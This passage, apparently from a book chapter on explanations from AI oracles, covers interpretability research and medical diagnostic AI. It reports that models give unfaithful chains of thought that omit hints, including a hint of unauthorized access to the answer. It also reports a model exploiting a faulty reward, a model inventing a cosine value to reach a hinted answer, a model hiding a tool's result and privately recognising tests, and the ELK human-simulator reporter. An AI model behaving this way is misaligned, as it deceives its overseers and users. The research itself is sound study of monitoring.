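So far the case for Scientist AI is almost entirely theoretical. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues reported that researchers had used the underlying methods to find causal theories in particular fields, but the theories were short and the networks were much smaller than those of the leading models. The 2026 paper contains no experiments. In the short term, LawZero plans to adapt an existing language model, but the full design has to be trained from scratch so that it never learns to imitate people. More honest answers from an adapted model would be encouraging, but they would not test the safety theorem.

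The paper suggests some tests for a small model. Researchers could ask it whether a claim is true and, separately, whether somebody made the claim, to check that it distinguishes the two. They could rephrase or translate a question to see whether the model's probability changes. They could also try subjects where the training data contained almost nothing but opinions, since the model is most likely to confuse "someone said it" with "it is true" there.

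## Language models that explain their own answers

Scientist AI is still mostly a proposal, but people already ask language models questions, and the models will explain their answers on request. These explanations are usually fluent and often right about the subject, though they may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59. The model runs two calculations in parallel. One estimates that the answer is about 92. The other uses only the last digits, and finds that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 makes a number ending in 5. The model answers 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

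When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones, "carried the 1" and then added the tens. Children learn that method at school, but the researchers found no sign of it in the calculation they had traced. They think the mismatch arose because nothing in training required the model's explanation to match its calculation. The model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people had written. It learned to add separately, as training adjusted its internal numbers until the answers came out right.

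The model's account would still help a child check that the answer is 95. An unfaithful explanation does more harm when people cannot check the answer independently. If a broken sensor caused an oracle to issue an evacuation warning, and the oracle explained the warning with a textbook account of soil erosion, the explanation would hide the fault.

### How the researchers traced the sum

A language model handles text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. For each token, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, known as activations. Individual activations are hard to interpret because each is involved in many unrelated tasks.

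Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network to imitate parts of the first using 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at any time. They could label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. One, for example, was active on sums of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. They calculated how strongly each feature raised or lowered the activity of the others, which gave them a graph of the steps from the question to the answer.

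Such a graph describes the imitation, so the researchers tested it by changing features in the original model. The feature for 6 + 9 also turned up unexpectedly in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model was predicting the year of publication. That year is 1959 (the year before the journal began) plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. James Woodward's account of explanation calls for this kind of evidence, in which changing the supposed cause changes the result in the expected way.

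The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are the successes. Even those graphs cover a small fraction of what the model does. The method relies on an imperfect imitation of the model, and nobody can interpret the part that the imitation fails to reproduce. The two calculations the researchers found are enough to produce 95, but they can't rule out that the model also did some carrying where they couldn't see it.

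The method also doesn't trace why attention, the mechanism that selects information from earlier in the text, selects what it does, so in another experiment the graph couldn't show why the model had used an answer suggested in the prompt. The model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the prompt mentioned that somebody had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model can't calculate that cosine directly, but it wrote down 0.8 as though it had, then multiplied by 5 to get 4. The graph showed that it had got the 0.8 by dividing the suggested 4 by 5. When the researchers suggested other answers, the written steps changed to reach those instead.

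### Does the written reasoning mention the hint?

Tracing one prompt can take an hour or two, even when it works. A quicker test uses the reasoning that many models now write out before they answer, called a chain of thought. Researchers plant a hint in the question, and if the hint changes the answer, faithful reasoning should mention it. The test goes back to a 2023 study by Miles Turpin and colleagues.

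Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used this test in their 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, and counted only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer. The six kinds of hint included a user's remark that a certain answer seemed right, data attached to the question that contained the answer, and a message saying that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than the reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

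In a second experiment, the researchers trained a model in six settings where a faulty scoring system rewarded it for choosing the hinted answer even when that answer was wrong. The model learned to choose the hinted answer on more than 99% of the questions, but in five of the six settings its reasoning mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

These percentages depend partly on what counts as mentioning a hint. In *Lie to Me* (2026), one automated grader judged 69.7% of the reasoning faithful and another judged 82.6% faithful. For hints based on the user's opinion, the graders were 43 percentage points apart. The ranking of the models hardly changed, so comparisons between models are more reliable than any single figure. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), the reasoning sometimes mentions a hint that the final answer leaves out, so someone who reads only the answer may learn even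 less about where it came from.

### Hints that take work to follow

A simple hint can influence a model without any written reasoning. In 2025 Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that if a hint is too complicated for a model to work out internally, the model has to write out its reasoning, where people can read it.

The earlier test used only Google's Gemini models. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) repeated it on 11 models from six families. Each model got 60 graduate-level science questions that it could usually answer correctly. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. Simple hints stated that answer in data attached to the question, while complex hints gave a rule for calculating it. A made-up example of such a rule is to multiply 47 by 89, divide by 4, and choose the option whose number matches the remainder.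 The product is 4,183 and the remainder is 3, so the hint points to the third option.

The researchers measured how often a model chose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and subtracted how often it chose the same answer when there was no hint. With simple hints, the difference ranged from 3 percentage points for two open models to 38 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. With complex hints, the difference fell to 5 points for GPT-5.5 and close to zero for most of the others. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of the complex hints but almost always mentioned them.

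This is encouraging for anyone who wants an oracle to give reasons, since the questions people most need help with tend to be hard. The cause of the improvement is less clear. The models may have been unable to work out the complex hints without writing out their reasoning, or they may have been less willing to follow a hint once they had spelled it out. When Dhoot and colleagues tried other kinds of hint, the models usually wrote out their working even if they could have managed without it. Models could lose this habit if developers penalized incriminating reasoning during training.

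The researchers could compare stages of training in OLMo-3, a family of open models. After training on example responses, the model often worked out the right answer, noted that the hint disagreed, and wrote that it would follow the hint anyway. The next stage trained it on pairs of responses, one preferred to the other. It then followed fewer hints, but when it did follow one, it tended to construct an argument for the hinted answer and present that answer as its own conclusion. This resembles the invented cosine, and would be harder for a reader to spot than an open admission of following the hint.

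Which questions count as hard also changes as models improve. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much more than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. So a more capable oracle might write out less of its reasoning.

### People invent reasons too

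People also give unfaithful explanations. In a 1977 paper, *Telling More Than We Can Know*, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a stall where shoppers judged four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

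Another of their experiments is even closer to the hint tests. People memorized pairs of words, some of which were meant to bring a particular answer to mind. Those who had learned "ocean–moon", for example, were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across all the word pairs, the hints raised the rate of intended answers from 10% to 20%. When asked to explain their choice, people seldom mentioned the word pairs. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

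Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often don't observe the causes of their choices. Instead, people guess from shared ideas about what usually causes such choices, and they guess right when the real cause happens to be plausible. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1 fits this description well, because it plausibly describes how somebody might add 36 and 59.

The psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon thought this was too pessimistic. They argued in 1980 that people can accurately report what they are attending to if they think aloud during a task, and that their reports become unreliable mainly when they have to explain afterwards why they did something. Similarly, a language model's written reasoning is most informative when the model needs it to reach the answer.

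John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that critics often apply a double standard by demanding a transparency from algorithms that no human judge or doctor could offer. They are right about demands for complete accounts, which the theorem on complete faithfulness shows may also have to be unreadably long.

But there are good reasons to expect better explanations from models than people can give. A shopper who is wrong about why she chose a pair of stockings affects only that purchase, while a hidden habit in a widely used model can affect millions of answers in the same way. Models are also easier to test. Researchers can give a model the same choice a thousand times, rearranging the options and clearing its memory each time, which they can't do with a shopper. A reasonable standard is that a model's explanation should correctly predict what would have changed its answer.

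### The guarded diamond

In a 2021 report, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu explained why rewarding models for good explanations could fail to train them to give faithful ones. They imagined an AI system that operates the locks and other defenses of a vault with a diamond inside. The defenses are too complicated for people to follow, so the owners judge the system by looking at the vault through a camera.

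Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, so the owners think it is still there. The system predicted what would happen in the vault, so its internal model may represent that the diamond is gone. The problem is how to get the system to report this.

The obvious method is to add a reporter, which reads the system's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" The owners train it on cases where they think they know the answer. At least two kinds of reporter would do well in that training. One translates what the system has represented about the diamond. The other, which Christiano and colleagues called a human simulator, predicts what the owners would believe after looking at the camera footage and gives that as its answer.

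Suppose the owners judge 9,990 of 10,000 training cases correctly and are fooled by the other 10. The honest reporter agrees with them 9,990 times, and the human simulator agrees all 10,000 times, so training on their approval favors the simulator. If the owners find and remove the ten bad cases, the two reporters score the same, and training still doesn't favor the honest one. They would then behave differently only when a thief fools the camera in a way the owners can't detect, which is when the owners most need the truth.

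Christiano and colleagues considered several remedies. The owners could study each case more carefully, perhaps with the help of other AI systems. That would catch more thefts, but a better simulator could predict what the careful owners would conclude. Training could also favor the simpler reporter, on the theory that simulating a human is complicated. But if the system represents the vault in terms very unlike ours, translating them could be even more complicated.

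The researchers looked for the worst case and counted a remedy as a failure if they could tell any plausible story in which it broke down. Real models may be easier cases, since their activity often contains recognizable ideas, such as "ends in 5". Still, the OLMo-3 result shows that training on preferred responses can coincide with more persuasive and less faithful explanations. Scientist AI would avoid training on people's approval, though Bengio accepts that it might still fail to put all the knowledge it contains into words.

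### Turning internal activity into text

Another approach is to read a model's internal activity directly instead of asking the model about it. In May 2026 Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, described an Anthropic tool that translates activations into ordinary English. Researchers don't know beforehand what an activation represents, so they can't grade a translation against the right answer. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* explains how they get around this:

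1. One copy of the model receives the activation from a single token and writes a description of it.
2. A second copy receives only the description and tries to rebuild the original list of numbers.
3. Training rewards the first copy when the rebuilt list is close to the original, and improves the second copy's rebuilding at the same time.

The score compares the error with the error from always guessing the average activation. Suppose the average is (0, 0), the original is (3, 4) and the rebuilt list is (2, 2). Guessing the average gives a squared error of 9 + 16 = 25, and the rebuilt list gives 1 + 4 = 5, so the score is 1 − 5/25 = 0.8. Real activations are much longer lists, and the finished tools score between 0.6 and 0.8 across many activations.

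This training doesn't rely on people to judge whether a description is true, so it avoids rewarding a translator for descriptions that match what people already believe. But it doesn't reward truth either, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code that looked like English and meant something else. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions or translated them into French. The rebuilt activations became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

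The descriptions contain many made-up claims. The researchers compared them with the text that the model had been reading. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, claims about the general topic were right about 64% of the time, but specific claims, such as quotations or numbers, were right only 24% of the time. For example, a description might correctly give the topic as a Korean dynasty but name a king whom the text never mentioned. Claims that recur over several neighboring tokens are more reliable.

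Those figures cover only claims about the text. Nobody can directly check a claim about what the model was thinking, so the researchers looked for outside evidence. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to questions in English. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, which suggested that the model had assumed the user was a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to look for, and find, training examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but not the answer.

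In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve a sum with a calculation tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the tool's result. According to the descriptions, it had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that, and a graph like the one for 36 + 59 supported this. The user got the right answer but a false impression of where it came from.

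The tool can also detect suspicions that a model doesn't put in writing. On 10 of 16 standard tests, more than 5% of the transcripts contained signs that Opus 4.6 had represented the situation as a test. On seven of those ten, its written reasoning never mentioned that it might be in a test. When the researchers rewrote test questions to look more like real requests, the signs became less frequent or stayed the same on all 11 tests. This is good evidence that the tool detects something real, but the researchers warn against reading its percentages as degrees of belief.

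### Could the translations predict what a model will do?

A description can be accurate without explaining anything. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such tools help people or programs predict a model's behavior. In one case, the open model Gemma-3-27B described a short piece of code that returns random whole numbers from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 attempts, it gave the range as 2 to 9. The code named its two inputs "max" and "min". After the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts, so the misleading names explain the error.

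The researchers collected thousands of explanations like this by changing prompts and measuring the effects. They then asked another AI model to predict whether a given change would alter the behavior. This model could read the conversation and, in some trials, use one of three tools for reading activations, including the translator. None of the tools made its predictions more accurate. The translations usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the resulting behavior, but they described the feature as causing the behavior for only 0.6% of the changes that had an effect.

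The same kinds of tools had done better in tests where researchers gave a model a hidden goal, but their success was still modest. The Decoder reports that AI investigators using the translator found the cause of a model's strange behavior in 12% of runs without seeing its training data, while those using other tools almost never did. Hidden goals produced by special training may also be easier to find than the causes of everyday mistakes.

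Karvonen and colleagues had more success training models to predict their own behavior. After training on some of the experiments, a model became much better at judging whether a change to the prompt would alter its answer, including in kinds of test it had not been trained on. It may have done this by learning general patterns rather than by inspecting itself. Either way, users could test the explanations.

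On 3 December 2026 Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its original aim of fully explaining how neural networks work. The team now favors research that could help with safety within about 18 months, partly because it increasingly needs interpretability tools to catch and investigate misbehavior by current models. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). Lindsey also reports that fully explaining a model has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already uses monitors based on these translation tools, but the team does not think they are reliable enough to be a primary defense. For now they are most useful for suggesting where to look. They did this with the Russian replies,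 but the proof came from the training data.

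## A hospital diagnosis: when an approximate model gives reason enough to act

Doctors often have to treat a patient before anyone is sure what is wrong with her. Nobody can give them a complete model of her body, so they need to know when an approximate answer is good enough to act on.

On 22 October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* that compared its AI system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians, who could consult reference materials. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, the system correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and the physicians 36.1%. On 325 more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80.3% and the physicians 46.8%.

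### A patient made of text

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, an earlier version of the work by Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), describes how the test runs. Each case begins with two or three sentences. For example, a 29-year-old woman has a sore throat with swelling and bleeding around her tonsils, and antibiotics have not helped. The physician or AI system can then ask a question, order a test or commit to a diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper holds the full case file and reveals a finding only when someone asks for it. Another model marks the final diagnosis as correct if it is close enough to the published one that the treatment would be largely the same.

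MAI-DxO makes one language model play a panel of five doctors. One lists the three most likely diseases with their probabilities, another picks the tests that would best tell them apart, and a third argues against the current favorite. The other two track costs and check for errors. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. Without the panel, OpenAI's model o3 treated an antibiotic as the likely cause, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered poisons from the start and asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests. The patient admitted drinking it, and tests confirmed this, at a total cost of $795.

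Neither the system nor the physicians examined a real patient. When either ordered a test that the original doctors never ran, the Gatekeeper made up a plausible result. Physicians who reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies objected to only eight and agreed that none revealed the diagnosis. But the made-up results come from a model that has access to the correct diagnosis, so they may fit that diagnosis more closely than real results would.

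The comparison also puts the physicians at a disadvantage. UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* notes that specialists or teams usually handle cases this difficult, and neither took part. In the 2025 version, physicians had to work without reference materials and got only 20% right, so the conditions probably make a large difference.

The emergency cases are closer to ordinary medicine, but Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* explains that they include only admitted patients whose records had an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis. Clinicians reviewed 71 of the records and corrected the diagnosis in 13, so some of the unreviewed diagnoses used as correct answers may also be wrong.

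Most of the system's accuracy comes from the language model, not the panel. Infobae's *Microsoft afirma que su IA diagnosticó casos médicos complejos más del doble* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 alone solved 78.9% of the hard cases, at an estimated $8,400 in tests per case. The panel added about four percentage points and cut that cost by about $3,000. It helped the newer GPT-5.5 more, raising its accuracy from 72% to almost 87%, according to Inc. Russia. On emergency cases, the panel made almost no difference with either model. The panel's debate may not show a doctor what made the diagnosis right, even though it reads like an explanation.

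Microsoft plans to test the system at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where consenting patients will receive standard care while researchers compare the system's recommendations with their doctors' decisions. The existing study is good evidence that the system can work out diagnoses from written findings, but it doesn't show whether patients do better when doctors follow the system's advice.

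### The chance at which treatment becomes worthwhile

An accuracy of 80% describes a group of cases. A doctor deciding about one patient needs to know how likely that patient is to have the disease and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

Suppose a 74-year-old woman has a new headache and a tender scalp. An oracle suggests giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause sudden, permanent blindness. Steroids usually prevent this, but patients take them for months or years, and they can thin the bones, raise blood sugar and disturb sleep. A biopsy of an artery in her temple would help settle the diagnosis, but the result takes days.

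Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published a simple rule for such choices in 1975. Let H be the harm of treating a patient who doesn't have the disease, B the benefit of treating one who does, and p the chance that this patient has it. Treatment gives her an expected benefit of p × B and an expected harm of (1 − p) × H. It is worthwhile if the benefit is larger, which happens when

p > H/(H + B)

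Suppose, on an invented scale, that the side effects do 2 units of harm and the untreated disease does 10 on average. Then H is 2 and B is 10 − 2 = 8, because sick patients suffer the side effects too. The threshold is 2/(2 + 8) = 0.2, so the doctor should treat if the chance of disease is above 20%.

If the oracle estimates the chance at 0.35, with a range of 0.25 to 0.45, the whole range lies above the threshold. The expected gain from treatment is 0.35 × 8 − 0.65 × 2 = 1.5 units. Even at the bottom of the range, it is 0.25 × 8 − 0.75 × 2 = 0.5 units. The doctor doesn't need to know which end is nearer the truth, because she would treat the patient in either case.

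With an estimate of 0.22 and a range from 0.12 to 0.32, she should treat if she has to decide now, but the expected gain is only 0.2 units and treating could easily be a mistake. Suppose the true chance is equally likely to be 0.12 or 0.32. Treating would lose 0.8 units at 0.12 and gain 1.2 at 0.32. If she could find out which it was, she would treat only at 0.32, for an average gain of 0.6 units. More information is therefore worth up to 0.4 units to this patient. For the patient with the range from 0.25 to 0.45, learning the exact chance would be worth nothing, because it could not change the treatment.

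Advice is therefore an adequate reason for a choice if that choice would still be best after allowing for the advice's likely error. This test requires much less than complete knowledge. The oracle's estimate could be off by ten percentage points, with no explanation of why the disease began or which arteries it has reached, and the doctor would still have enough reason to prescribe steroids. The same test explains why a one-in-twenty chance of a dam failure can justify an evacuation. If a family's safety is worth a thousand times the trouble of a needless night in a school hall, leaving is the better choice whenever the chance of failure is above about one in a thousand.

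### When the range or the harms are wrong

All of this depends on the range, and many systems don't give one. Even Scientist AI, which is designed to report a range, would calculate it only from the theories it had considered. A hospital can check an oracle's probabilities against outcomes. Among patients the oracle assigns a 35% chance of disease, about 35 in 100 should turn out to have it. High accuracy doesn't show that the probabilities are reliable, because a system that is right 80% of the time may report 99% confidence every time.

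Probabilities that are reliable in one hospital may also be wrong in another. Suppose half the patients referred to a specialist clinic have the disease, and a certain finding is three times as common in patients with the disease as in those without it. A patient at the clinic with that finding has a 75% chance of disease. In a general practice where only 5% of similar patients have the disease, the finding raises the odds from 1:19 to 3:19, or a chance of about 14%. That is below the 20% threshold, so a system that had learned from the clinic's patients would recommend steroids for many people who are better off without them.

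The hard cases in Microsoft's test have this weakness. Nori and colleagues note that no patient was healthy or had a harmless condition, so they could not measure how often the system finds a disease that isn't there. Without that rate, a doctor can't tell how many healthy patients would suffer the harm H.

A choice that can be undone also needs less evidence than one that can't. The doctor can start steroids today and stop next week if the biopsy finds nothing. Suppose one week of the drug does 0.2 units of harm, and the biopsy is reliable. The threshold for starting is then 0.2/(0.2 + 8), or about 2%, which is why doctors often treat suspected giant cell arteritis before the biopsy. Removing an organ can't be undone, so if a patient can safely wait for another test, her surgeon should usually want it, even when the estimate is already above the threshold.

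*From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, makes similar points in its seven questions to ask about an AI tool. It advises clinicians to ask whether researchers studied patients like theirs, what happens when the tool is wrong, and who is accountable. The first question is which decision the tool changes, because a tool that leads to no action is rarely ready for use.

### Can an explanation expose bad advice?

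So far the doctor has relied on a number and a track record, without any explanation of how the oracle got the number. Regulators have often hoped that explanations would protect patients, because a doctor who can see an adviser's reasoning might notice mistakes in it.

An early large test of this was discouraging. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 clinicians in 13 US states to judge whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. On their own, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Advice from a reasonably accurate AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points if it came with a heat map showing which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the model.

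The researchers had also built deliberately biased models, including one that rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, heat maps could show that such a model was relying on irrelevant features, such as the low bone density common in old age. Biased advice lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and 9.1 points with them. The 2.3-point difference could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2.

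Experience isn't much protection against bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The most experienced readers were accurate 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For the least experienced readers, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

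These studies tested advice from image software or a simulation of it. Language models can give reasons in words, which a doctor might find easier to judge than a colored patch on an X-ray. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that this helps. In the study, 101 US radiologists were given 20 cases with scans. One group worked alone. Other groups saw GPT-4's advice as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possibilities, or step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over working alone. The bare diagnosis raised it by 5.0 points and the list by 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant.

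Spitzer and colleagues believe that the reasoning helped radiologists to recognize GPT-4's errors. Their figures on how often the radiologists followed its advice give that only limited support:

| What the radiologist saw | Followed correct diagnoses | Followed wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked possibilities | 75–88% | 63–80% |
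| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

Where there are two figures, one is for cases with a correct explanation and the other for cases with an incorrect one. Radiologists who read the step-by-step reasoning accepted correct diagnoses more often than those who had little or no explanation, and accepted wrong ones about as often. GPT-4 was also right on 80% of the cases when it wrote out its reasoning, compared with 75% when it did not. The benefit to radiologists remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference, but disappeared in the cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong in every format. The reasoning may therefore have helped mostly by making correct diagnoses more convincing.

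The ranked list did badly, although doctors reason with such lists. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five possibilities seems complete, so the reader stops looking for a sixth.

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked ten clinicians to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days when working alone and 15.7 days when they could see an AI model's estimate. When the model also showed similar images from its training data, the error was 14.3 days, which was not a significant improvement. Some clinicians did worse with the explanations than without, and the researchers could not predict which ones from what they knew beforehand. The clinicians' confidence still rose slightly. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports a similar pattern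 for 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. They got 82.5% right alone, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% when heat maps were added.

Written reasoning doesn't reliably undo the harm of bad advice either. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that, for rare blood diseases, biased answers removed much of the benefit physicians had gained from using the models, and adding the model's reasoning didn't restore it. Training doctors also doesn't remove the danger. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan, where physicians took a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Some then received ChatGPT advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases. NEJM Clinician reports that physicians who received the flawed advice scored significantly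 lower. But *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* cites an experiment in which explanations did make clinicians better at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones.

### The cost of second-guessing good advice

An explanation can also lead a doctor to reject correct advice. Suppose an oracle is wrong in 5 of every 100 cases, and its explanations lead doctors to catch 40% of the errors but also to reject 3% of the correct advice. In 100 cases, the doctors catch 2 errors and reject 2.85 correct answers on average. If they always find the right answer when they reject bad advice, and always go wrong when they reject good advice, the explanations leave patients slightly worse off.

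Whether explanations prevent more errors than they add depends on how often the advice is wrong. If doctors catch bad advice and reject good advice at the same rates as before, the two effects are equal when about 7% of the advice is wrong. If 17% were wrong, roughly MAI-DxO's error rate on the hard cases, explanations would prevent 6.8 errors per 100 cases and add 2.5. If 1% were wrong, they would prevent 0.4 and add almost 3. Doctors would have to become much better at telling good advice from bad before they could usefully check a nearly perfect oracle.

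Some errors do more harm than others, so counting them isn't quite enough. At an error rate of 5%, explanations would still be worthwhile if the average error they prevented did at least 1.43 times as much harm as the average error they added. That could well be the case if doctors mostly catch glaring mistakes, such as recommending a drug the patient is allergic to, and mostly quibble with minor advice.

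A doctor who can question the adviser may do better than one who only reads an explanation. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a randomized trial in which general cardiologists judged that 6.5% of the responses from Google's system AMIE contained clinically significant hallucinations, or made-up claims. Many were mild, such as assuming the patient's sex. The cardiologists noticed most of them, and AMIE would correct itself when asked. With the cardiologists overseeing the system, the combined assessments had fewer errors overall. The 6.5% rate is close to the break-even point in the invented example, but here the doctors seem to have helped.

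### Readable models or tested ones?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that, for high-stakes decisions, people should stop trying to explain black boxes and use models that are readable in the first place. She pointed out that an explanation added afterwards can't match the original model completely, because one that did would be the same as the model. She was especially scornful of heat maps. In one of her examples, a network labels a photograph of a husky, and the map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks much like the map for "transverse flute".

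A well-known case from pneumonia research supports Rudin. In the 1990s researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could send low-risk patients home. One model produced readable rules, including one that said asthma lowers the risk of death. Asthmatic patients in the records did die less often, but only because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra care saved many of them. Sending them home because of this rule could have killed them. A neural network trained on the same data made more accurate predictions, but the researchers decided not to use it because it might have learned the same pattern, or others like it, without anyone being able to tell.

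Also in 2019, the philosopher Alex John London replied to the demand for explanations by pointing to medical practice. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still can't fully explain how lithium stabilizes mood in people with bipolar disorder. They use these drugs because trials have shown how they affect patients. London thinks doctors can likewise have good reason to trust an AI system if tests show that it is accurate in the setting where they will use it.

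A doctor who insists on an explanation can also be misled, because a convincing explanation can be wrong. In the 1980s doctors gave many heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because survivors with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. The reasoning was clear and most cardiologists accepted it. Then a large trial found that patients on two of these drugs died more than twice as often as patients on a placebo.

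London could answer the asthma example by saying that the pneumonia model needed a better test. Checking its predictions against old records could not reveal the fault, because asthmatic patients got intensive care in those records too. A trial in which the model's advice changed treatment would have revealed it. Rudin has a strong reply, which is that a doctor could find the fault by reading one line instead of counting deaths in a trial. Unlike a pill, which contains the same molecule in every hospital, a model can also start giving wrong advice when a hospital buys a new scanner or changes how it keeps records, and someone would then have to test it again.

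Much of the dispute depends on whether readable models are less accurate. Rudin holds that they often are not, especially when the data are meaningful measurements such as age and blood pressure. For the pneumonia patients, a scoring sheet might do nearly as well as a neural network, in which case using the network would be foolish. Accurate readable models are harder to build for free conversation and medical images. If a readable model correctly diagnosed 70 emergency cases in 100 and an opaque one 80, choosing the readable model would mean ten more wrong diagnoses. High stakes make both the missing reasons and the extra mistakes more serious.

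Rudin's group has also developed readable models for images, which classify a picture by comparing its parts with those of known examples. The fetal-age model that Nicolson and colleagues tested was of this type. It estimated ages better than the clinicians did, which supports Rudin's claim about accuracy. But a model that is readable in principle can still be of little use to the people who have to read it. One participant found the explanations "very confusing", and others noticed that the model's method of assessing images differed from a clinician's.

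Other writers think both sides overlook the patient. The philosophers Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch argued in 2021 that doctors owe patients the information they need to take part in decisions about their care, and that a doctor who has no idea why a system recommends something cannot provide that information. This obligation would remain even if explanations prevented no errors. European law also entitles people to reasons for some automated decisions.

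London could reply that doctors obtain valid consent for lithium without explaining how it works, by telling the patient its likely effects, its side effects and the alternatives. Bjerring and Busch could answer that the patient may also want to know why the doctor thinks she has this illness and not another, since she may know something that doesn't fit. They could tell Rudin that giving the patient a readable scoring sheet isn't the same as giving her a reason. A fluent explanation that doesn't match how the system reached its answer would mislead her while making her feel informed.

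Some people look for a compromise based on risk. *AI agents in Alzheimer's disease management* cites a review for the view that low-risk screening can do without explanations if it is accurate, while high-risk treatment needs a full justification. This is sensible if "justification" means the reason for the treatment. The doctor should tell the woman with the headache that she has about a one-in-three chance of a disease that could blind her, what the steroids may do to her, and how accurate the oracle's estimates have been for patients like her. The doctor can do that without being able to explain the oracle's internal calculations. Rudin's demand for a readable model is strongest where nobody has tested the estimates, because the doctor then has no other way to find out whether to trust them.

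### Two patients with the same chance of disease

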